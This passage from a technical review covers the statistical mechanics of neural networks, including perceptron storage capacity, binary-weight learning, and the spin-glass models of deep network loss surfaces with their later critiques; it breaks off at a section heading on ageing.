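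A neuron with N weights can produce exactly half of the lists when the number of patterns p is 2N. With 100 weights, it can produce about 93% of the lists for 180 patterns and 9% for 220. With 1,000 weights and the same loads of 1.8 and 2.2 patterns per weight, it can produce more than 99.999% and about 0.001% of the lists, so the drop becomes a sharp threshold as N grows. *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings* (Krauth and Mézard, 1989) credits this analysis to Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965. Gardner's method confirmed the threshold and extended it to other margins and to biased or correlated patterns.

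Gardner used replicas to average the logarithm of V, as with the partition function of a spin glass, because the average of V itself does not show the threshold. At κ = 0, that average is exactly $2^{-p}$, which never reaches zero because a few sets of patterns still have solutions above a load of 2.

Here the replicas are n weight vectors that must all satisfy the same patterns. For one random pattern, their n stabilities are jointly Gaussian, and the correlation between two of them is the overlap of the two weight vectors. If every pair has the same overlap q, one can write each stability as $\sqrt q\,t + \sqrt{1-q}\,z_a$, where t is common to all the copies and $z_a$ belongs to copy a alone. Once t is known, the copies satisfy the pattern independently of one another. Letting n go to zero gives

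$$\frac{\langle \ln V\rangle}{N} = \underset{q}{\rm extr}\left\{\alpha\left\langle \ln H\!\left(\frac{\kappa+\sqrt q\,t}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right)\right\rangle_t + \frac{1}{2}\ln(1-q) + \frac{q}{2(1-q)}\right\}$$

where H(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x, and "extr" means that q takes the value that makes the bracket stationary. The first term is the cost of satisfying the patterns, and the others are the entropy of weight vectors with overlap q. Two solutions picked at random have overlap zero if there are no patterns. As the load rises they become more alike, and at the capacity q reaches 1 because the region of solutions has shrunk to a point.

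### Two patterns per weight

Near q = 1, the logarithm of H is close to zero if t is below -κ and close to $-(t+\kappa)^2/[2(1-q)]$ if t is above it. Balancing the largest terms gives the capacity:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_c} = \int_{-\kappa}^{\infty} \frac{dt}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-t^2/2}\,(t+\kappa)^2$$

The quantity t + κ is how far the weights must lift a pattern that would otherwise miss the margin. At capacity, the squares of these lifts, summed over all patterns, equal N, the squared length of the weight vector.

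For κ = 0 the integral covers half of a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, so it equals 1/2 and the capacity is 2. Half of the 2N patterns then need lifting, and the weights lift them exactly to the border. That gives N equations for N weights, which explains why only one solution remains. Larger margins reduce the capacity to 0.96 at κ = 0.5, 0.52 at κ = 1 and 0.20 at κ = 2.

Networks using the Hebb rule lose their memories at a load of 0.138, so the best weights can store more than fourteen times as many patterns. This comparison understates the advantage of the best weights, because the Hebb limit allows over 1% of the neurons to be wrong and Gardner's limit allows none. However, a pattern stored with a margin of zero may be unrecoverable from a damaged cue.

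Comparing stabilities shows what the Hebb rule does wrong:

| Load | Average stability, Hebb rule | Patterns the neuron gets wrong, Hebb rule | Lowest stability, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 0.08% | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 7.9% | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 24.0% | 0 |

Hebbian weights point along the sum of all the patterns, which maximizes the average stability. But the stabilities scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 1, so some are far higher than necessary while others are negative. The best weights have a slightly lower average in exchange for raising the lowest stabilities. One pass through the patterns can't find these weights, because the Hebb rule doesn't depend on which patterns have low stability.

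The assumption of equal overlaps is sound for real-valued weights because each pattern confines the weights to one side of a plane, so the solutions form a single convex region without separate valleys. Mézard rederived Gardner's results without replicas, by adding one pattern or one weight at a time. He found that the assumption corresponds to two physical conditions. Among the solutions, different weights must vary almost independently, and so must the stabilities of different patterns. *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* (2001) later proved the formula for the volume at every load and a criterion for when such correlations factorise.

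Mézard also derived TAP equations for a single set of patterns. They resemble those of the Hopfield model but give the average of each *weight* over the solutions, together with a number for each pattern that measures how tightly that pattern constrains the solutions.

### Why descent works for one layer

Knowing that good weights exist doesn't provide a way to find them. Gardner's energy counts errors, so it is flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps, and a method that moves downhill can't use it. Sompolinsky discusses smoother energies that add up a penalty for each pattern. With suitable penalties, these energies have no local minima apart from the lowest states.

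A short argument shows why, for a penalty that falls steadily to zero as the field reaches a required value. Suppose the current weights violate some patterns, and that somewhere there is a solution. Move the weights in a straight line towards it. The field produced by each pattern is a sum of weights times fixed numbers, so it changes at a constant rate along the line. Fields that are too low rise, and those that are high enough stay so. The total penalty falls from the first step, and the starting point cannot have been a local minimum. (The argument leaves the length of the weight vector free, and one can rescale it afterwards.)

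The perceptron learning rule, which Frank Rosenblatt developed around 1960, is similar to descent on such a surface. Whenever the neuron gets a pattern wrong, the rule adds that pattern's Hebbian contribution to the weights once more. Take a neuron with five inputs and five patterns, each already multiplied by the desired output:

| Pattern | Weighted sum, Hebb rule | Weighted sum after one correction |
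|---|---|---|
| +++++ | -1 | 4 |
| +---- | 11 | 8 |
| ++--- | 9 | 8 |
| +-+-- | 9 | 8 |
| +--+- | 9 | 8 |

Adding up the patterns gives the Hebbian weights (5, -1, -1, -1, -3), apart from a constant factor. These weights misclassify the first pattern because the other four resemble one another and outweigh it in the sum. Adding the first pattern a second time changes the weights to (6, 0, 0, 0, -2), and all five sums are positive.

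With a related penalty, every field must equal a fixed value instead of exceeding it. This leads to a rule like that of Bernard Widrow's Adaline, another single-layer machine from the same period. The p inequalities become p linear equations. With N weights, random equations have a solution only up to about p = N, which is half the capacity under the inequalities.

For a single layer, the theory did explain something about training. Solutions exist up to a load of 2, and simple descent reaches them because the surface has no bad valleys. Mézard adds that known algorithms can even find the weights with the largest possible margin. Choromanska and colleagues said in 2015 that earlier spin-glass work had not explained optimisation, but they had rugged surfaces in mind.

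Sompolinsky doubted that the brain learns this way, since the network has to see its patterns together or go through the list many times. The weights also generally come out asymmetric, so the trained network may have a loss landscape but no energy landscape for its neurons. One advantage of the asymmetry is that it acts like noise when the network is far from a memory but not when it is close to one, so continuing fluctuations are a sign that recall has failed.

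### Weights of plus or minus one

Restricting every weight to +1 or -1 changes the problem. Krauth and Mézard had a practical reason to study this case, because a device cannot store weights with infinite precision, and one bit per weight is the lowest precision possible. Keeping only the signs of the Hebb rule's weights gives a capacity of about 0.1, and they wanted to know how much better the best binary weights could do.

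N binary weights have $2^N$ possible settings, and when κ = 0 each setting satisfies all p random patterns with probability $2^{-p}$. On average, $2^{N-p}$ settings work. When the load p/N is above 1, this average is below one and shrinks as N grows, so the capacity cannot exceed 1. The same limit follows from counting bits, since N binary weights hold N bits and cannot store more than N random outputs.

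Gardner and Derrida's calculation with equal overlaps nevertheless gave a capacity of 4/π, or about 1.27. Krauth and Mézard located four special loads in the theory:

| Load | What happens there |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | With equal overlaps, the entropy at zero temperature becomes negative |
| 1 | The average number of solutions falls to one |
| 1.015 | Small differences between the overlaps begin to grow |
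| 1.27 | With equal overlaps, the lowest energy rises above zero |

They concluded that the true capacity is about 0.83, where the entropy reaches zero and no solutions remain. Between 0.83 and 1.015, the equal-overlap solution is wrong even though it passes the stability test that exposed the error in the SK model. Replica symmetry breaking lowers the calculated capacity by about a third here, compared with a change of only 0.2% in the Hopfield model.

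A geometric argument gives almost the same answer. The binary settings are $2^N$ points on Gardner's sphere. If they are placed at random relative to the region of real-valued solutions, the region should lose its last binary point when it has shrunk to a fraction $2^{-N}$ of the sphere. By Gardner's formula, this happens at a load of 0.85. The argument isn't exact, because the shape of the region is not completely random.

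Simulations by others on rather small systems had given 0.75 ± 0.05, which Krauth and Mézard called marginally compatible with their result. Agreement was better at a load of 10, where only a negative margin is possible. The theory predicted a best margin of -1.508, and simulations gave -1.52 ± 0.02.

The way solutions disappear as the load rises matters for training. Real-valued solutions draw together into a point, but binary ones disappear while they are still far apart. In the equal-overlap calculation, two typical binary solutions at capacity have an overlap of only 0.56, so they differ in 22% of their weights. In Krauth and Mézard's corrected theory, the copies form groups whose members have an overlap of 1 with one another, so each valley in effect contains a single configuration.

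### Solutions with neighbours

Zecchina and Perrupato write that typical solutions of the binary problem are also isolated well below the capacity. They compare the landscape to a golf course, with holes that can't be detected from a distance. The landscape also has exponentially many local minima, which trap any method that samples weights according to the Boltzmann distribution.

Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, studied a related neuron that is easier to analyse and helps explain why these solutions are isolated. Its weights are ±1, and it must keep every stability between -κ and κ. In a typical solution, many patterns lie very close to these borders, and flipping one weight moves every stability by roughly $1/\sqrt N$. For κ = 1, 1,000 weights and 500 patterns, Barbier's distribution of stabilities in typical solutions implies that a single flip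 pushes about nine patterns over a border. With a million weights and the same load, a flip would push out nearly 300, so the isolation is worse in larger networks.

Yet some algorithms solve such problems efficiently. Zecchina and Perrupato explain this with solutions so rare that the ordinary entropy calculation misses them. To find them, theorists gave each solution W extra weight according to its surroundings:

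$$Z(d,y) = \sum_{W\ \text{a solution}} \mathcal{N}(W,d)^{\,y}$$

where $\mathcal{N}(W,d)$ is the number of other solutions that differ from W in a fraction d of the weights. At y = 0 every solution counts equally and the isolated ones dominate. Raising y shifts the balance towards solutions in crowded regions, as lowering the temperature shifts it towards low energies. The calculation revealed dense clusters of solutions at every load below the capacity. The clusters attract many algorithms that change a few weights at a time, and their members also generalise well to new inputs.

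Zecchina and Perrupato report that the densest clusters seem to be connected up to a load of about 0.77 and to break apart above it. They conjecture that learning is hard for any efficient algorithm between 0.77 and 0.833, even though exponentially many solutions exist. The conjecture rests on a replica calculation with equal overlaps, which becomes inconsistent at 0.77, so the exact boundary is less certain than the capacity.

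Barbier looked for something more specific than a dense neighbourhood. He counted chains of solutions in which each differs from the next in a very small fraction of its weights, so that an algorithm could move along the chain without raising the error. The last column of this table follows from the known condition for a solution to exist:

| κ | Chains exist up to a load of | Solutions exist up to a load of |
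|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.82 |
| 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.92 |

For each κ, there is a wide range of loads at which solutions exist but no path connects them. Solutions on a chain keep their patterns away from the borders, and this robustness increases as the load approaches the limit. Having a dense neighbourhood is a weaker condition than lying on a chain, because a solution can have others at every distance without a path leading to them. Barbier finds that this weaker condition overestimates the load up to which training stays easy.

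The evidence that algorithms can use these paths is strongest for a simpler family of chains, in which each solution depends only on its immediate neighbours. In earlier work, a modified Monte Carlo method reached these chains, which are accessible at κ = 1 up to a load of about 0.74. The higher limit of 0.98 comes from an approximate calculation of the most numerous chains.

Adding weights can also create connected regions of solutions. Zecchina and Perrupato describe a network that passes its inputs through a layer of fixed random weights and trains only a second layer of binary weights. With the number of examples held constant, a small second layer has no solution. A larger one has solutions, but they are isolated or lie in separate clusters, and none of the tested algorithms could fit the data. When the layer is larger still, the clusters merge and the algorithms succeed. Even then,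 isolated solutions that generalise poorly vastly outnumber the others, so counting solutions would mislead us about which ones training finds.

### Learning from a teacher

Storing random patterns tests a network's memory, but most networks have to learn a rule. In the usual model, a teacher network with hidden weights labels random inputs, and a student network of the same kind learns from those examples. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated training as a noisy process that ends in a Boltzmann distribution over the student's weights, with the training error as the energy. They found that the number of examples a student needs is proportional to its number of weights.

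Let R be the overlap between student and teacher. Each divides the space of inputs with a plane, and they disagree on the inputs that lie between the two planes. The student's error on a new input is therefore

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos R$$

The calculation is short in the high-temperature limit, one of the cases Seung and colleagues studied. Both the temperature T and the number of examples per weight, α, are large, and only their ratio matters. With so many examples, the average error on the training set is practically the same as the error on new inputs, and the randomness of the examples drops out. For binary weights, the free energy per weight, divided by T, is

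$$\frac{\alpha}{T}\,\varepsilon(R) - S(R)$$

where S is the entropy function from the Hopfield model with few patterns. The first term favours agreement with the teacher. The second favours a student with little resemblance to it, because there are far more of those. For real-valued weights, $\tfrac12\ln(1-R^2)$ replaces S. Minimising the two expressions gives very different learning curves:

| α/T | Error with binary weights | Error with real-valued weights |
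|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 40% |
| 1.6 | 32% | 35% |
| 1.8 | 0% | 33% |
| 5 | 0% | 18% |
| 10 | 0% | 10% |

With real-valued weights, the error falls gradually and is close to T/α when there are many examples. With binary weights, it drops suddenly from about 30% to zero when α/T reaches 1.70. Binary weights cannot all be slightly wrong at once, so there are too few alternatives close to the teacher for entropy to offset their higher error. Seung and colleagues found more generally that the error follows an inverse power law in smooth networks, while other networks can improve suddenly.

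The jump describes the state of lowest free energy, which a real training run may not reach. Between α/T = 1.70 and 2.08, the poor state remains a local minimum of the free energy, and its error falls only from 30% to 19%. A large student that starts with random weights would stay there for a time that grows exponentially with N, even though the teacher's weights already have the lowest free energy. Beyond 2.08, that minimum disappears.

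Without noise, exponentially many binary students fit all the examples until the load reaches about 1.25 examples per weight, above which only the teacher does. Zecchina and Perrupato, who give this figure, expect the search to become hard at about 1.1. The examples can thus determine the rule before any known efficient method could recover it.

Many rules are too complicated for the student to reproduce exactly. For these rules, *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* describes spin-glass phases of the weights, in which high barriers separate many equally good minima. More noise during training does not always make such a student generalise worse.

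Most of these calculations assume that the inputs are independent random numbers. Kabashima (2007), in *Inference from correlated patterns*, objected that real data are correlated, so the theory is hard to use for data analysis beyond a conceptual level. He proposed describing the correlations by the eigenvalues of the data's correlation matrix. His method still assumes that the corresponding eigenvectors are random, and it applies only to single-layer networks.

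### Several layers

The argument for why descent succeeds does not extend to networks with hidden neurons. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons solves a task that needs them to respond differently. Swapping the two neurons, along with their connections, gives another solution that behaves identically. Halfway along the straight line between these solutions, the two neurons have the same weights, so the network cannot do the task. The solutions therefore cannot form one convex region. This does not prove that bad minima exist, because a curved path might connect the two solutions without an increase in error.

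In 1988, Sompolinsky expected the error surface to have many local minima for complex tasks, and he left open whether gradient descent would be useful on large problems. He gave no calculation for such a surface and no estimate of how much higher the error would be at its local minima than at the best one. If most of them have nearly the lowest possible error, it makes little difference which one training reaches.

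## The loss of a deep network as a spin-glass Hamiltonian, 2014 and 2015

By 2014, experience with large networks suggested that most of their minima have nearly the same error. Choromanska and colleagues recall that small networks trained unreliably in the late 1980s and early 1990s, whereas large ones kept reaching about the same performance from different random starts. To explain this, researchers turned to the mathematics of random surfaces in many dimensions.

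### Saddle points

The gradient is zero at a critical point, so plain gradient descent stops there. The index of a critical point is the number of directions in which the surface curves downward. A local minimum has index zero. A saddle curves upward in some directions and downward in others, so descent can continue after a small push.

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddles hinder the training of large networks more than local minima do. If each of 1,000 directions were independently as likely to curve up as down, only one critical point in $2^{1000}$ would be a minimum. But Bray and Dean (2007) had found that in random Gaussian functions of many variables, the share of directions that curve down at a critical point rises steadily with the error. In such functions, a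 critical point far above the lowest error is therefore almost certainly a saddle, and nearly all local minima have an error close to the lowest.

Dauphin and colleagues tested this on small networks, using reduced versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They located critical points with Newton's method, which converges to saddles as readily as to minima. The points fell along a curve on which error rose with index, as in Bray and Dean's theory. The eigenvalues of the Hessian did not quite follow the semicircle that the theory predicts, and many were close to zero. Such flat directions form plateaus around saddles, where descent can slow so much that it seems to have reached a minimum.

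This was evidence that a network's error resembles a random Gaussian function, but it did not explain why. Choromanska and colleagues set out to derive the resemblance from the network's structure.

### From layers to paths

Their network has H layers of weights and a single output. Its neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and otherwise output zero. For a given example, each neuron is therefore either on or off, and the output is a sum over all paths that lead from an input to the output:

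$$Y = q\sum_{\rm paths} X\,A\;w^{(1)}w^{(2)}\cdots w^{(H)}$$

Here X is the input value where the path begins, A is 1 if every neuron on the path is on and 0 otherwise, and the w's are the H weights along the path. The constant q only sets the scale. So far the formula is exact.

A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons has H = 3. It contains 100 × 50 × 50 = 250,000 paths but only 7,550 weights, so the paths share weights. They also share inputs, since 2,500 paths begin at each input.

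To make the sum tractable, Choromanska and colleagues assumed that every path has its own input, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the example, this replaces 100 input values with 250,000. They also assumed that every path is on with the same probability, independently of the inputs, and averaged over whether the paths are on or off. This average removes the network's nonlinearity and leaves an expression that is linear in the inputs and a polynomial of degree H in the weights.

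### From paths to spins

In a spin glass with three-spin interactions, every triple of spins has a coupling, but most triples of weights in a network do not lie on a common path. Choromanska and colleagues removed this difference by assuming that the weights take only Λ distinct values, where Λ is the Hth root of the number of paths. They also assumed that these values are spread so evenly over the network that each ordered combination of H values occurs on one path. In the example, 63³ is about 250,000, so Λ is 63 and the 7,550 weights share 63 values.

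To justify this, they cited studies in which up to 95% of a network's parameters could be treated as redundant with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing 95% in the example would still leave 378 free parameters, six times as many as the model allows. The gap is wider for larger networks. With 1,000 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the model would require about two million weights to share 1,000 values, whereas keeping 5% of the weights would leave 100,000 free parameters.

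Choromanska and colleagues also trained a network whose weights could take only three values, which reduced its accuracy on part of MNIST by less than 2.5%. However, training determined which weight took which value, whereas the spin-glass model fixes in advance which weights share a value and lets only the values change.

They had bounds for both steps, but only on the correlation between the outputs of the original and simplified networks. Two highly correlated functions can still have very different critical points, because small ripples on a smooth surface create many minima while barely changing its height.

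The last assumption fixes the sum of the squared values, which places them on a sphere. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021) find this assumption easy to justify because it resembles the usual penalty on large weights.

The output still has to become a loss. Suppose the label is S or -S, where S is the largest output the model can produce, and the loss is the distance between label and output. The output never exceeds S, so the loss is S - Y for one label and S + Y for the other. Since the Gaussian inputs are as likely to be positive as negative, Y and -Y have the same distribution. For either label, the loss is therefore a constant plus a random function of the form

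$$L(w) = \frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda} X_{i_1\dots i_H}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_H}, \qquad \frac{1}{\Lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{\Lambda} w_i^2 = 1$$

This is the Hamiltonian of the spherical H-spin glass. The weight values are its spins, though they are real numbers instead of ±1, and the input data are its couplings. Choromanska and colleagues reached the same form for the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is classified correctly with a sufficient margin. To do so, they needed another independence assumption, about which examples still contribute to the loss.

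### The threshold energy

Mathematicians had already counted this model's critical points. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, showed that the Hessian at a critical point is a random symmetric matrix plus a shift that depends only on the energy. If the energy per spin is u, the eigenvalues of a large system fill a semicircle centred at -Hu, with a radius of $2\sqrt{H(H-1)}$. Going down in energy moves the semicircle to the right. It lies entirely above zero once u falls below $-E_\infty$, where

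$$E_\infty = 2\sqrt{\frac{H-1}{H}}$$

For H = 3 this threshold is at -1.633. The share of the semicircle below zero gives the typical share of downward directions at each energy:

| Energy per spin, H = 3 | Directions that curve downward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| -0.5 | 31% |
| -1 | 14% |
| -1.5 | 1.4% |
| -1.633 | 0% |

With 1,000 spins, a critical point at an energy of -1.5 typically has about 14 directions in which descent can continue. Auffinger and colleagues proved that, for any fixed index, the probability that even one critical point with that index exists above the threshold shrinks like $e^{-c\Lambda^2}$, where c is a positive constant.

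The lowest energy for H = 3 is -1.657 per spin, so all critical points of low index lie in a narrow band between -1.657 and -1.633. The band has layers. From the formulas of Auffinger and colleagues, only minima occur up to about -1.653. Saddles of index 1 join them between there and -1.650, followed by saddles of index 2, and so on up to the threshold. The number of minima grows as $e^{0.0132\Lambda}$, which is roughly half a million for 1,000 spins, compared with about $10^{150}$ critical points of all kinds. (A misprint in the 2015 paper's version of the formula would give about $10^{96}$ minima.)

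Most of the minima lie near the top of the band. Choromanska and colleagues concluded that descent passes the saddles and gets trapped close to the threshold. To go lower, it would have to cross barriers that grow with Λ, which would take exponentially long and lower the energy by only about 1.5%.

In *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes* (2014), Sagun, Güney and colleagues simulated this descent for H = 3, with 5,000 runs for each system size. The runs stopped at widely scattered energies in small systems, but in a narrow range just above -1.633 in large ones.

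Auffinger and colleagues averaged their counts over the couplings, and a few rare samples can dominate such an average. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (2026) gives a later theorem for typical samples that covers energies inside the band for every H of 3 or more.

### How the band depends on depth

The same formulas give the band for other numbers of layers:

| H | Threshold per spin | Lowest energy per spin | Gap, as a share of the lowest energy | Growth rate of the number of minima |
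|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | -1.414 | -1.414 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | -1.633 | -1.657 | 1.5% | 0.013 |
| 5 | -1.789 | -1.888 | 5.3% | 0.093 |
| 10 | -1.897 | -2.135 | 11% | 0.299 |

The band widens with depth. In this model, descent in a ten-layer network would stop 11% short of the lowest energy, so the claim that all minima are about equally good is weaker for deep networks.

At H = 2 the band vanishes. The growth rate of the number of minima is

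$$\frac12\ln(H-1) - \frac{H-2}{H}$$

and both terms are zero. The reason is simple linear algebra. With pairwise interactions the energy is $w^{\top}Mw$ for a symmetric random matrix M, and its gradient is 2Mw. At a critical point on the sphere the gradient must be parallel to w, which makes w an eigenvector of M. There are Λ eigenvectors, each with two possible signs, and so 2Λ critical points. The two that belong to the lowest eigenvalue are the only minima, and both have the lowest energy. Every critical point in between is a saddle, and descent from almost any start reaches the bottom.

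Pairwise interactions are enough to produce a rugged energy surface in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick and Hopfield models because each spin can only be +1 or -1. When the spins can vary continuously on a sphere, a rugged surface requires interactions among at least three spins at a time.

### A thousand networks of each size

Choromanska and colleagues compared the model with networks trained on MNIST digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. They trained 1,000 networks at each size (25, 50, 100, 250 and 500 hidden neurons) using stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. They also ran gradient descent on spin glasses of 25 to 500 spins. In both cases, small systems ended with widely varying losses, some of them poor, and the spread narrowed as the systems grew.

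The resemblance supports the general idea more than the derivation. All of these networks had one hidden layer, so H = 2, and in that case the model has no band and no poor minima at any size. The theory is also about the training loss, but the published distributions show the test loss, rescaled with a fitted curve so that networks of different sizes can be compared.

To check whether training had stopped at poor saddles, they calculated the Hessian at the solutions for networks of up to 100 hidden neurons. At most about 1% of the directions curved downward. Even 1% is at least 25 directions in a network with 100 inputs and 25 hidden neurons, which has at least 2,500 weights. In the spin glass with H = 3, saddles where 1% of directions curve downward lie at an energy of about -1.53, clearly above the threshold. They also tried simulated annealing, a random search at a slowly falling temperature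 that uses no gradients. It found no better solutions than gradient descent had.

They also measured how closely the training loss of a network predicted its test loss:

| Hidden neurons | Correlation between training and test loss |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.41 |

Choromanska and colleagues took the decline in correlation as a sign that searching for the lowest training loss is of little use in large networks and may even lead to overfitting. The figures support the first claim better than the second, because the correlation is still positive at 500 neurons, so networks with a lower training loss still tended to do better on the test. Part of the decline would also be expected even if the relationship had not changed, since a correlation usually falls when one of the two quantities varies less.

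Sagun and colleagues, who included LeCun and Ben Arous from the 2015 paper, tried a task with a known solution. They trained a teacher network with two hidden layers on half of the MNIST training set, then trained students on the teacher's answers for the other half. A student at least as large as the teacher can copy it exactly, but none did. The training loss levelled off near 0.017 for students of every size, and larger students varied less in test error. Sagun and colleagues guessed that this level corresponds to the spin-glass threshold. If the students minimised cross-entropy, as the teacher had, there is a simpler explanation, because cross-entropy stays above zero even for a perfect copy when the teacher's answers are uncertain.

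They were also more cautious about the theory. They argued that the two systems "are not mathematically analogous" because spins and weights are connected differently. They thought both might be special cases of a more general, undiscovered phenomenon.

### A claim about earlier work

Choromanska and colleagues discuss the 1985 paper by Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky and the 1997 paper by Nakanishi and Takayama as prior work. They write that neither tried to use spin-glass theory to explain the optimisation of a "highly non-convex neural network objective". This is correct, because the weights are fixed in both papers.

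The two Hamiltonians have little in common beyond the name:

| | Hopfield model | Model of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | N neuron states, each +1 or -1 | Λ weight values, real numbers on a sphere |
| Interactions | Between pairs | Among H variables at a time, one for each layer |
| Disorder | Stored patterns, which make the couplings correlated | Input data, treated as independent Gaussian couplings |
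| A low minimum | Often a memory | A set of weights with a low training loss |
| Question | Which patterns can the network recall? | How good are the weights where training stops? |

The claim would be too strong, though, as a description of the whole field. Gardner had treated training error as a Hamiltonian of the weights by 1988, and Sompolinsky had asked in a survey that year whether descent can succeed on such surfaces. Baskerville and colleagues cite Gardner's work among the early links between spin glasses and simpler networks.

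Choromanska and colleagues cite physicists who studied gradient learning in multilayer networks in the 1990s. In one of those studies, Saad and Solla followed a student network as it learned from a teacher network. According to Dauphin and colleagues, the student could remain on a plateau where its hidden neurons all computed similar functions, until the downward directions of a saddle allowed the neurons to specialise. The new elements in 2015 were a Hamiltonian for networks of any depth and a count of its critical points.

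### Labels that make no difference

Choromanska and colleagues acknowledged that their assumptions were "possibly unrealistic". Later that year, in *Open Problem*, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) asked other researchers whether some of these assumptions could be dropped.

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, listed seven assumptions and pointed out that they remove both the network's nonlinearity and the target from the loss. The loss therefore has the same distribution whatever the correct labels are.

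In the 2015 model, each training example contributes its own independent Gaussian couplings, so averaging the loss over $m$ examples makes the couplings smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$. With enough data, the loss surface becomes flat. In a real task, the labels depend on the inputs, and more data makes the shape of the surface clearer. The model therefore describes a network that has nothing to learn, and the hills and valleys of its loss surface are noise.

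Kawaguchi kept the labels and dropped most of the assumptions. He still assumed that every path is on with the same probability, independently of the inputs and weights. Averaging over which paths are on before squaring the error turns the ReLU network into a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add. He proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of such a network's loss is a global minimum.

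A linear network with two weights, an input of 1 and a target of 1 has the loss $\frac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, which is zero wherever $w_1w_2 = 1$. The only other critical point is at $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, where the surface curves down along $w_1 = w_2$ and up along $w_1 = -w_2$. With three weights, the loss $\frac12(w_1w_2w_3-1)^2$ has no curvature at the origin in any direction, although raising all three weights together lowers it. Kawaguchi showed that networks with at least two hidden layers have such saddles. Methods that look for negative curvature cannot detect them.

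So two simplifications of the same network, which share the assumption about paths, lead to different surfaces, one with exponentially many minima at slightly different heights and the other with no poor minima. The ruggedness of the 2015 model therefore cannot come from depth alone and also requires the independent random inputs. Neither model shows how the nonlinearity affects the surface, because both average it out.

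### Replies about independence

Chaudhari and Soatto (2015), in *On the Energy Landscape of Deep Networks*, tried to justify treating paths as independent, instead of assuming it. In their network most weights are zero and the rest are random. Some paths still depend on one another, but they contribute little to the loss, which again takes the form of a spin-glass Hamiltonian. The network must be so sparse that, with six hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, each neuron would have only about three nonzero connections to the next layer. Chaudhari and Soatto note that about 95% of the weights in a typical network are close to zero, but in layers of this size that would still leave each neuron with about 50 connections.

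Adding a random linear term to the Hamiltonian acts like a magnetic field, and for H = 3 a field stronger than about 1.7 times the couplings leaves a single minimum. Chaudhari and Soatto also applied this to training, starting with a strong field and gradually weakening it. This improved the accuracy of convolutional networks on new MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, although those networks are quite unlike the sparse random ones in the theory.

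Baskerville and colleagues asked whether the result depends on ReLUs. They approximated other activation functions by several straight pieces and assumed that the piece that applies is random. The loss is then the same spin glass plus a term that does not depend on the data. This term changes the finer details of the count of critical points but not its exponential growth rate or the band. Baskerville and colleagues concluded that the derivation does not depend on one particular activation function, but also that it does not capture the effect of choosing between them, which can make a large difference to training in practice. Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, used two interacting spin glasses to extend the approach to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other.

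Baskerville and colleagues also tested the assumption that neurons switch on and off by chance, which they considered perhaps the hardest to accept. If it were true, every neuron would be on for nearly the same share of the examples, and with 10,000 examples these shares should differ by only about half a percentage point. In ReLU networks trained on MNIST, they differed widely. The share of neurons that were on did vary little from one example to another in most cases tested. The assumption held better before training, at least for a fully connected network with random inputs, so the model may suit the start of training better than the end, where its conclusions about minima apply.

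### Minima at separate levels

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, kept both the nonlinearity and the labels. They studied a student network with one hidden layer of K ReLU neurons that learns from a teacher with M such neurons. The inputs are Gaussian, but every neuron receives the same input, and the loss is the exact average over all possible inputs.

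Its minima do not crowd into a narrow band. They form families at clearly separate loss levels, according to how many of the student's neurons point away from the teacher's. The other neurons adjust to offset the error of these reversed neurons, and this removes the gradient that would otherwise turn them back. Huang and colleagues started 10,000 runs for each of three student sizes, with a teacher of 17 neurons:

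| Reversed neurons at the end | 17 student neurons | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (lowest loss) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

A student network the same size as its teacher usually gets stuck in a poor minimum, but two extra neurons are almost always enough to prevent this. In a separate comparison of training methods, plain gradient descent with 19 neurons reached the lowest loss in only 77.5% of runs, so it is more certain that extra neurons help than that two are almost always enough. An extra neuron makes the simplest poor minima unstable, but some of the more complicated ones remain.

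This contradicts the spin-glass model where the two can be compared. A network with one hidden layer has H = 2, for which the model predicts that descent reaches the lowest loss from almost every start. When Huang and colleagues trained both layers of the 17-neuron student, only 13.24% of the runs reached it. More weights alone do not help, because the equations for the minima are the same for any number of inputs. A student with 17 neurons can therefore have millions of weights and the same poor minima. In this task, training becomes easier when the student has more neurons than the teacher. The 2015 model has no teacher, so it cannot represent this comparison.

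## Do trained networks behave like spin glasses? Tests from 2018

Physicists usually recognise a glass by how its motion keeps slowing down long after the material has cooled. From 2018, some researchers tested whether a network's weights slow down in the same way during training. Others returned to treating the neurons as spins, but used the weights of trained networks.

### Ageing

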